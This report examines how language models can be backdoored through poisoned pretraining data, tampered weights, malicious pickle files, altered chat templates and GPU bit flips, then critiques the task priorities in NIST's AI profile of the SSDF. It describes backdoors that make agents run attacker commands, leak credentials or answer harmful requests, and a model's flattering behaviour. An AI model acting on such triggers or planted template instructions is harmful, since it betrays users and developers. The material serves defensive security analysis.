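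The effect of false claims on a model might depend on their share of the training data rather than their absolute number. Clean data contains nothing to counteract a meaningless trigger, but it contains thousands of correct documents that counteract a false claim about vaccines, and a larger dataset contains more such documents.

A newer experiment offers some evidence against this. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short passages that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They trained five sizes of model on about 40 tokens per parameter and measured how much more often each preferred the favoured company than a clean model did. They reported the poison only as a share, but multiplying it by the size of each dataset gives the amount:

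| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poisoned data had similar effects, even though the poisoned share of the training data was ten times smaller for the larger model. The amount explains these results better than the share does. Still, the web probably has fewer direct comparisons of Boeing with Airbus than statements about vaccine safety, so the poisoned data about Boeing and Airbus had less other text to outweigh.

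### Larger models

The experiments described here don't establish that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. That conclusion depends on four premises: that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at a larger scale, that this also holds for complex behaviour, that the attacker can get documents past the developer's filters, and that later training doesn't remove the backdoor. The best evidence for each premise comes from a different attack, and none of the experiments tested all four together at anything near frontier scale.

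The first premise has the most support. Counting the half-size runs, the datasets of Souly and colleagues ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Reaching 11 trillion tokens, the estimate quoted earlier for a 520-billion-parameter model, requires extrapolating by another factor of 42. The number of documents an attacker needs might start to climb somewhere in that range, but even if it doubled from 250 to 500, the attack would be hardly any harder. Dilution would protect the largest models only if the number rose sharply.

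Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that the finished model is small and cheap to run. Souly and colleagues trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, and did so only with their two smallest models.

### More harmful behaviour

In its summary of the 250-document experiment, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, which was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands.

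The two triggers were a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests with such a path, and on 50.9% of individual tries. With the rare string, it issued the command at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the agent almost never issued the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on capability tests.

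The wording of the poison had a large effect. Hu and colleagues first tried documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command, but these reached only 3.2% with the file path. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule as fact, in the style of technical notes. They suggest that such documents give the model a belief it can act on in new settings, while imitation teaches a response that later training easily overwrites.

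So pretraining poison can produce seriously harmful actions, but 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting any success in 32 tries. These were short documents, and together they held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model. This suggests that harmful actions take more poison than gibberish does. It is a loose comparison, because Hu and colleagues measured their agent after all its later training and ran the low-dose test only once. (With 20 times as much poison the rate was actually lower, at 0.8%, which shows how noisy these small figures are.)

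The harmful command was also a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that adds a different subtle flaw to each program the model writes would be more useful to many attackers, but Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data can create a lasting backdoor of this kind.

### Getting poison into the dataset

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it there from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this could be cheap. Many large image datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists have since expired. An attacker who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it.

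Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 images made a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged requests for images without serving any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

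Text datasets are also exposed through Wikipedia, which developers often take from periodic snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the snapshot program copies a page stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying times were predictable.

Dataset makers have fixed part of this problem. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted the recommended hash checks. The most popular download tool also gained support for them. But three large datasets released after the warning still had no hashes. The checks also reject pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed.

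For language models, the open question is whether planted text survives the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments posted under articles and blog posts. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the attack on stored copies without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

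0.034 × 0.72 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this, and an attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts.

The effect of 250 such comments might not match that of the 250 documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Data processing can also easily remove gibberish before training. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and when Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. They tested only one public set of filters, and the leading companies keep theirs secret.

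### Surviving post-training

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether poisoning survives post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planted four kinds of attack in models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a preference-training method. The fourth, meant to make models answer dangerous requests, did not persist as strongly, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The gibberish attack survived even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

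Other experiments found that later training weakened or removed a backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document experiment as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues did not post-train those models. They did post-train the models with a backdoor that switched them to German. Training on questions in German with answers in English cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and up to 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 made models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time after a trigger, and that a round of DPO on clean data then deactivated the backdoor.

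Post-training may mainly remove behaviour that it trains against, which would explain much of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German when they wrote their corrective examples. Safety training also directly targets compliance with dangerous requests. But the developers in the experiment by Hu and colleagues had no reason to include examples about file paths, and post-training strengthened the backdoor. It worked on 30% of triggered requests after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning, because the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. DPO and reinforcement learning hardly changed the figure.

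A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger may therefore struggle to find or remove it. The TrojAI report describes backdoors that withstood fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. Researchers had built these backdoors themselves, with far more control over training than someone who posts text on the web would have.

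It is also unclear whether attacks are less likely to survive post-training in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the attack with the file path survived better as model size increased, at 13.1% for 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after supervised fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The trigger may again explain the difference, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can shift a general preference without changing the response to a particular file path.

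## Tampering with weights and configuration directly

An attacker who poisons training data has to get past the developer's filters, and the effect has to survive post-training. Someone who alters the finished model faces neither obstacle, but has to get people to run the altered copy. This is fairly easy with published models, because volunteers constantly convert, compress and re-upload them on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. If a company keeps its model private, the attacker needs write access to the company's storage or a way to interfere with the machines that run the model.

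| What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | Would an ordinary accuracy test notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The original weights, and a way to get an altered copy to users | Rarely |
| The file that carries the weights | A way to get someone to load the file | No, because the model itself can be sound |
| The chat template shipped with the weights | A way to get an altered copy to users | No, unless the test happens to contain the trigger |
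| Bits in memory while the model runs | Permission to run programs on the same GPU | Yes, but only on the affected machine |

### Weights

In an early demonstration in July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The company called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of the real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on a public benchmark was within about 0.1 percentage points of the original's. The false answer needed no trigger, but a tester would have found it only by asking about the Moon landing.

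Newer attacks target models that act as agents. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the backdoor was triggered while the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex, the model leaked the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery created the backdoor with training data, but for a company that downloads the finished model, the attack is model poisoning.

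A backdoor's trigger can be a type of situation instead of a fixed phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tuning run for each. The models had to recognise the triggering situation from many small cues. This kind of trigger is harder to train, but it leaves defenders no string to search for.

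The attacker can also confine the changes to a small part of the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, a study by the Israeli company Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, attacked a component that some new models use as a memory. It is a large table of learned values, and the model looks up entries using the last few tokens it has read. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the entries affect the rest of the computation. Roughly:

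contribution = gate × transformed table entries

The same few tokens always retrieve the same entries, so a trigger phrase has a predictable effect.

Fogel and colleagues first studied a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters that chose among five tools. After the attack, the model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present, and 0.1% of the time on matching inputs without it. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was still 99.6%. To locate the backdoor, they swapped parts of the altered model for clean ones. With clean table entries, the attack worked only 0.15% of the time, even with the trigger in the input. It worked 95.1% of the time with clean gates and altered contributions, but only 8.9% of the time with altered gates and clean contributions. The backdoor was therefore mostly in what the memory contributed, and hardly at all in how far the gate opened.

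They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million of them, or 0.019%, so that a meaningless string would make the model comply with harmful requests. They trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of such requests:

| Share of harmful requests answered | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
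| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

On 100 ordinary factual questions, an altered copy of the model got 84 right and the original got 87, a gap that could easily be chance. Without the trigger, the altered copy was no more willing than the original to answer harmful requests, so a standard safety test would have missed the attack too.

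The 32.8 million parameters, 0.019% of the total, take up about 66 megabytes at two bytes each, and changing even one of them changes the file's hash. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. A check limited to the main network or the memory table would have missed the attack, which changed only the parameters connecting the two.

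Some backdoors stay inactive, even when their trigger is present, until the customer adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. In one test of the model as downloaded, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After the researchers customised the model with a lightweight method, prompt learning, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. Customers who test a model only before adapting it would miss the backdoor.

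### Files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if the weights inside it are sound. For years, developers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can include arbitrary commands, so just loading the file can give an attacker control of the computer. Testing the model's accuracy doesn't protect against this, because the tester has to load the file first.

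In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with hidden harmful code. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports that most seemed to be harmless demonstrations, but ten were malicious. One of them opened a connection that let a remote attacker control the user's machine. In May 2026, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* described pickle files on Hugging Face that posed as weights for an adaptation layer. When Ali loaded them in a controlled setting, they ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them.

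Safer formats store weights without executable code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, contains only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so a program can read the file without running code from it. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, still accepts pickle files, but since 2025 it has loaded them by default in a restricted mode that blocks most commands. People who use older versions or turn the restriction off are still exposed.

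A safe format for weights doesn't protect someone who runs other files from the same download. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page that included a script for loading the model. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords. The page recorded 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, though HiddenLayer thought the figure was almost certainly inflated. Many users treat a high download count as a sign that a model is safe, which gives attackers a reason to inflate it.

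### Altered chat templates

A chat model's prompt template, or chat template, is a small program that runs on every request. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. An attacker can edit the template to add a hidden instruction to the model's input whenever a trigger phrase appears. This requires no training and does not change the weights.

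In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another version of the attack, the models inserted the attacker's chosen web addresses more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, there was no measurable change. The attack added fewer than ten lines of code to templates that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's automated scans missed them. The attack relies on the model following instructions, so training a model to follow them better may also make it more vulnerable. A separate study, *BadTemplate* (2026), also hid instructions in the template without training the model.

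In June 2025, Pillar Security (2025) reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Their responses indicated that they did not consider it a vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models they download.

By November 2026, attackers were using altered templates. A security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads, according to a Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the model file contained a password-stealing Windows program, which software for running models ignores. The altered template made the model begin every reply with a command to start the program. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command. Three other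 repositories targeted AI agents that can run commands themselves, and their templates contained hidden instructions to download and run a script.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. That may be an underestimate, because a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it looks for. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that the attackers first offered clean files, then altered the template on 26 November, after people had begun downloading them. A user who checked the first version and then updated would have got the altered one. Switching to safetensors would not have helped, because those models also rely on a template, stored in a separate file.

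Altered templates are easier to review than altered weights because people can read them, but a company has to think to check them. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files, so a reviewer can compare most templates with a known original. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey that checked about 157,000 GGUF models for templates that departed from common patterns.

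### Bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model's weights while the model is running, without altering the file on disk. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on an NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000, which is a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attack could flip eight bits across the four sections of memory tested.

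In an attack on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, flipping a single bit was enough to ruin a model. Five of the 16 bits form an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the rest of the calculation. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, fell from 80% to under 0.1%. Flipping bits that store a number's finer digits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

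The attacker has to run programs on the same card as the victim, with both users' data in the same part of its memory. The attack also works only if the victim has turned off error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

Testing the model on another machine or checking the hash of the stored file would not detect the attack. But anyone using a ruined classifier would notice quickly, and reloading the weights from disk would repair it, so the attack is better suited to sabotage than to planting a lasting backdoor. Earlier research inserted backdoors by flipping bits, but this requires flipping particular bits, and an attacker with only eight to choose from has little control.

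That limit has since weakened. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the same type of card. Error correction, the defence that NVIDIA recommends, no longer suffices, because it can't repair two flipped bits in the same small block of data and may not detect three. With error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. The researchers also used the attack to gain administrator rights, which would allow an attacker to alter weights at will. They tested only cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas chips built for large data centres, such as the A100, use another type.

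### Backdoors that no test can detect

Testers usually miss a backdoor because they don't know its trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

A company might hire a contractor to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest contractor could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key. Anyone with the key could then get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

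To define "undetectable", suppose a tester receives one model, which came from either honest training or the dishonest contractor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) | ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of that length, so the contractor can make detection as unlikely as desired by using a longer key. Under this definition, a test that flags every model is useless, because it flags honest ones just as often.

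The scope of the proof depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, the contractor can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model gives the contractor's chosen output if the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would require the tester to forge a signature.

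If the tester can also read every weight, the main proof covers only a simple type of model called random Fourier features. The training program for such a model picks random features of the input and learns only how much weight to give each one. The contractor picks the features from a subtly skewed distribution but otherwise trains the model honestly. Telling the skewed choices from honest ones would require solving "continuous learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for small neural networks with one layer of random weights.

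The result shows that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, but the backdoors people actually build may still be detectable. The proof for testers who can read the weights doesn't extend to language models trained in the usual way. The version with signatures works on any classifier, but a tester who can read the weights could look for the part that checks signatures. The definition of undetectability also assumes that the tester has no clean copy for comparison. The program that rejected the altered Qwen model only had to notice that the file had changed. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there is no clean copy. Users may be able to disable a backdoor that they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues describe adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's outputs, which can drown out the attacker's tiny changes.

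The theorem rules out certifying an arbitrary model as clean by testing its answers, however many tests it passes. Microsoft and NVIDIA make a similar point in guidance quoted by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They recommend confirming where a model came from before testing its behaviour.

### When a customer weakens a model by accident

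Suppose a hospital downloads an open model that refuses dangerous requests. It fine-tunes the model on its own letters, then compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits so it runs on cheaper hardware. The new version writes better letters but refuses fewer dangerous requests. The hospital doesn't notice because it tests only the letters.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting how well it does its tasks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even training on harmless examples made chat models comply with harmful requests more often.

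The hospital has not tampered with the model. Tampering is a breach of integrity, meaning an unauthorised change to a file, and the hospital was entitled to change its own copy. The weaker safeguards don't prove tampering, because a customer could get the same result by deliberately removing the safeguards from its own copy. An engineer who compressed the live model without the approval that the hospital's rules required would be tampering, even with a good intention such as saving money.

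The change, authorised or not, makes earlier evidence about the model out of date. The publisher's signature doesn't match the new file, and the publisher's safety tests were done on a model the hospital no longer runs. If the hospital passes the new version to a clinic under the original name, the clinic will rely on those tests by mistake.

The case is harder if an attacker prepared the download so that adapting it would activate a backdoor, as in BadBone. Researchers have also built models that behave well until someone compresses them. In both cases the hospital's own work triggers the harm, but the tampering happened before the download. To check for such tampering, the hospital could repeat the same fine-tuning and compression on a copy with a valid signature from the publisher. If that copy also refuses less often, the hospital's changes are the more likely cause, unless the publisher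 planted the backdoor.

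## What the AI profile adds to the general framework, and how it ranks tasks

NIST wrote the general SSDF to protect code. An attacker can poison training data or edit weights without changing the code, so a developer could follow the general SSDF closely and still release a sabotaged model. The AI profile fills part of this gap with new tasks for data and weights. It also adds AI-specific advice to most of the existing tasks and gives every task a priority.

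### Groups, practices and tasks

At the top level, the SSDF has four groups. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, the framework's home page, gives the aim of each:

| Group | Aim | Tasks in SSDF 1.1 | Tasks in the AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | Get people, processes and technology ready for secure development | 13 | 14 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Guard every component against tampering and unauthorised access | 4 | 6 |
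| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Release software with as few weaknesses as possible | 16 | 19 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Find the weaknesses that remain, deal with them and prevent similar ones | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 42 | 48 |

Each group contains practices, which are goals, and each practice contains tasks, which are actions that help reach the goal. Version 1.1 has 19 practices and the profile has 20. For each task, the SSDF gives examples of tools or methods an organisation could use, and references to other standards.

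A community profile is a set of SSDF practices and tasks adapted to a particular use. Outside organisations may write their own, but NIST's page lists none so far. A profile supplements the SSDF and doesn't replace it. Ten of the AI profile's 48 tasks have no AI-specific advice. For one of these, PO.5.2, on securing developers' computers, readers have to turn to the SSDF, whose examples include requiring a second form of login and giving developers separate machines for everything other than development.

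An identifier gives the path through these levels. In PS.1.3.R1, PS is the group, 1 is the practice, 3 is the task, and R1 is the task's first recommendation, to keep weights and configuration parameters separate from training data. The last letter shows how strong the advice is. The profile contains 59 recommendations (R), which an organisation should follow, 16 considerations (C), which it should consider following, and 11 notes (N), which only give information.

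Two items about model weights show how a recommendation differs from a consideration. Under recommendation PS.1.1.R4, a developer should permit only indirect access to weights, for instance through a service that runs the model and returns its answers. Under consideration PS.1.1.C1, the developer should consider preventing all human access to them. A company can satisfy C1 by discussing it, even if it decides that its engineers still need a supervised way to inspect the weights, but discussion alone does not satisfy R4.

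### The six new tasks

The profile adds six tasks and one practice, PW.3, which covers data integrity. Three of the tasks belong to PW.3 and three to existing practices.

| Task | Priority | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously watch the systems used for development for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Stop anyone without permission from reading or changing the data used to train, test, fine-tune or align a model |
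| PS.1.3 | High | Do the same for weights and configuration parameters |
| PW.3.1 | High | Before using data, check it for poisoning, bias, lack of variety and tampering, and deal with what turns up |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Record where data came from, and list the data whose origin is unknown |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include examples of attacks in the training and test data, so that the model resists them better |

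PS.1.2 and PW.3.1 both protect training data from corruption, but PS.1.2 covers data the developer already holds, while PW.3.1 is for finding data that were bad when they arrived, which can't be detected with a hash.

The distinction matters for closed loops. In Hillel and colleagues' coin-flip attack, the attacker has permission to rate answers, so nobody modifies the data without authorisation. A developer could therefore carry out PS.1.2 perfectly and still not stop the attack. Of the three tasks that protect data and weights directly, only PW.3.1 gives the developer a reason to look for it.

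PW.3's title refers to confirming the integrity of data, but its tasks are broader. Booth and colleagues also include bias and lack of variety, which can occur in data that nobody has tampered with. This makes PW.3.1 relevant to model collapse as well as to attacks.

PW.3.3 can conflict with PW.3.1. Suppose a developer collects requests that trick models into giving dangerous answers, pairs each with a refusal, and adds them to the training data. A filter for poisoned data may remove these examples because they contain the same requests an attacker would use. If an intruder replaces the refusals with compliant answers, the examples become poison. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend testing such examples and controlling how developers use them.

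PO.5.3 could apply to any software, but its two recommendations are specific to AI. Developers should monitor every component that hosts a model or related resources, such as weights, configuration parameters or training datasets, and their tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold.

The profile also rewords two practices and three existing tasks. PS.1 covers "code and data" where the SSDF has only code, and PO.5 adds model training to the environments that developers should protect. The most demanding change is in PW.2.1, on reviewing a product's design. The SSDF accepts a review by a qualified person who didn't work on the design, automated checks, or both, while the profile calls for both.

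### What High, Medium and Low mean

The general framework doesn't rank its tasks. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, the draft of a new edition, state that its tasks "are not prioritized" and that their order doesn't indicate importance. The AI profile gives each task one of three priorities:

- High: critically important for the security of AI model development, compared with other tasks
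- Medium: directly supports the security of AI model development
- Low: beneficial for secure software development, but generally no more important than most other tasks

By these definitions, 21 tasks are High, 22 are Medium and 5 are Low. The ranking is little help to a small company that can afford only ten tasks this year, because it doesn't show which of the 21 High tasks to choose.

The priority levels are also defined in different ways: High by comparison with other tasks, Medium by what a task contributes, and Low by reference to software in general. A task can meet the definitions of both High and Medium, since anything critical to AI security presumably supports it directly. Each task probably gets the highest priority it qualifies for, but Booth and colleagues don't give reasons for individual rankings, so readers can't check this.

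The profile gives prevention a higher priority than response, rating eight of the 14 tasks for preparing the organisation High, compared with two of the nine for responding to vulnerabilities. All four tasks on finding and learning from root causes are Medium, which may be too low for models that developers retrain often. For example, OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it understood why earlier models kept mentioning goblins, and the new model had the same problem.

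### Where the ranking conflicts with itself

If one task depends on another, it makes little sense to rank the second task lower. The profile does this in at least three places:

| High-priority work | What it depends on | Priority of that task |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the provenance of data before use (PW.3.1) | A record of where the data came from (PW.3.2) | Medium |
| Return to an earlier version of a model when necessary (RV.2.2) | Archived copies of earlier releases (PS.3.1) | Low |
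| Verify the integrity of a model from another organisation (PW.4.4) | Hashes or signatures published by the supplier (PS.2.1) | Medium |

Tracking provenance means recording where data came from and what people did to them, and verifying it means checking that the record is true. Tracking is ranked Medium, while verification is part of PW.3.1, which is ranked High. Under PW.3.1, developers should verify provenance "when known". A developer who keeps no records knows the provenance of very little data and so has little to verify, which makes that part of PW.3.1 easier to meet.

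The ranking has some justification. Most of PW.3.1 involves examining the data itself, and a developer can search a text for signs of poisoning without knowing who wrote it. PW.3.2 also closes the loophole for anyone who carries it out, because it includes listing data of unknown origin.

The conflict over archiving is harder to defend. RV.2.2 includes setting criteria for when to stop using a model and return to a previous version "and its components". OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. A company that followed the Low priority for archiving might keep the old weights but lose the matching tokenizer or prompt template, and the restored model would then behave differently.

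The Low priority may reflect how much PS.3.1 covers. Besides the release itself, a developer should keep records of the whole training process, the reasons for choosing the model, and the versions of the tools that prepared the data. Much of this is useful for later investigations but unnecessary for an emergency rollback. Splitting the task in two would have allowed a High priority for the files that a rollback needs.

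PW.4.4 and PS.2.1 usually fall to different organisations. A hospital that downloads a model can't compare its hash with the original if the supplier never published one. The profile ranks publishing the hash as only Medium priority, even though it takes a few minutes and every customer's check depends on it.

Raising each of these three tasks to the level of the work that depends on it would make the ranking more consistent. It would also make the ranking even less selective, because 24 of the 48 tasks would then be rated High.

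Switching from pickle to safetensors, a safe file format, takes a developer little effort and protects everyone who loads the file. The profile includes this advice only as a consideration under PW.6.1, a Low-priority task about compilers and other build tools. Booth and colleagues rank tasks rather than the individual pieces of advice under them, so the advice has no priority of its own. Low is reasonable for the task, because build tools matter less for a model than for an ordinary program, but it understates the value of switching formats.

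The advice is more emphatic for people who download models. Under PW.4.4, which is ranked High, organisations should scan models from elsewhere for malicious content and test them before use. Scanners miss some malicious content, as Hugging Face's did with altered chat templates. A file format that can't carry commands protects even people who never run a scanner.

### Criticisms of the profile's form

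At a workshop in January 2024, NIST asked whether something other than a community profile would better meet the executive order's demands, according to *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems* (Beveridge, 2024), slides from the event. NIST chose the profile, published a draft on 29 April and gave the public five weeks to comment. NIST (2024) lists more than two dozen respondents, including OpenAI, Google and IBM. NIST published the final version on 26 July.

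One criticism is that the profile sets out what to do but not how. M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, asked in *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* how organisations would implement the recommendations, and whether these applied to supply chains, finished products or both. It also wanted more detail on supply chains, since most organisations will get their models from someone else.

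Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their advice covers the "what", and write that a future edition may add examples of the "how". Until then, they refer readers to the examples in the SSDF. NIST argues more generally that describing outcomes lets organisations of any size use the framework with any technology. Detailed instructions also date quickly. For example, advice from a few years ago on loading pickle files safely would have missed the restricted mode that PyTorch now uses by default.

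This reply works better for the older tasks than for the six new ones, which aren't in the SSDF and so have no examples there. Developers can borrow some examples from neighbouring tasks. The SSDF suggests hashes for protecting code, for instance, and a hash works just as well on a weights file. But it has nothing comparable for the work developers have the least experience with, such as finding poisoned text in a training set. NIST has since worked on practical guidance for software in general. ANSI's *Improving Software Development Security* (2025) describes draft guidelines, based on the SSDF, that a NIST consortium was developing with 14 industry partners.

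The profile also gives no measure of success. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, argued that security controls are inadequate "without a scaled approach to guarantee and measure their adoption". It proposed adding automated tools to many of the tasks, for example to check compliance. OpenPolicy works with start-ups that sell such tools, so it has an interest in the proposal. NIST did not adopt its wording on automated compliance checks, and the final version recommends periodic audits of models instead of the continuous ones OpenPolicy wanted.

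The criticism is sound, even if the proposed remedy is self-interested. Two developers who "analyze data for signs of data poisoning" have both carried out PW.3.1, even if one's filter catches 10% of the bad examples and the other's catches 90%. In the earlier illustration of a loop, where each bad example produced 1.5 more, the poisoning would keep growing at the first developer and stay bounded at the second. Measuring adoption, as OpenPolicy suggested, wouldn't distinguish them either. To tell them apart, each developer would have to plant known poisoned examples and count how many its filter catches.

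NIST leaves each organisation to define its own criteria for security checks under PO.4.1, and the SSDF suggests using performance and risk indicators. A developer can therefore set demanding targets, but a customer can't compare two suppliers who have each chosen their own criteria.

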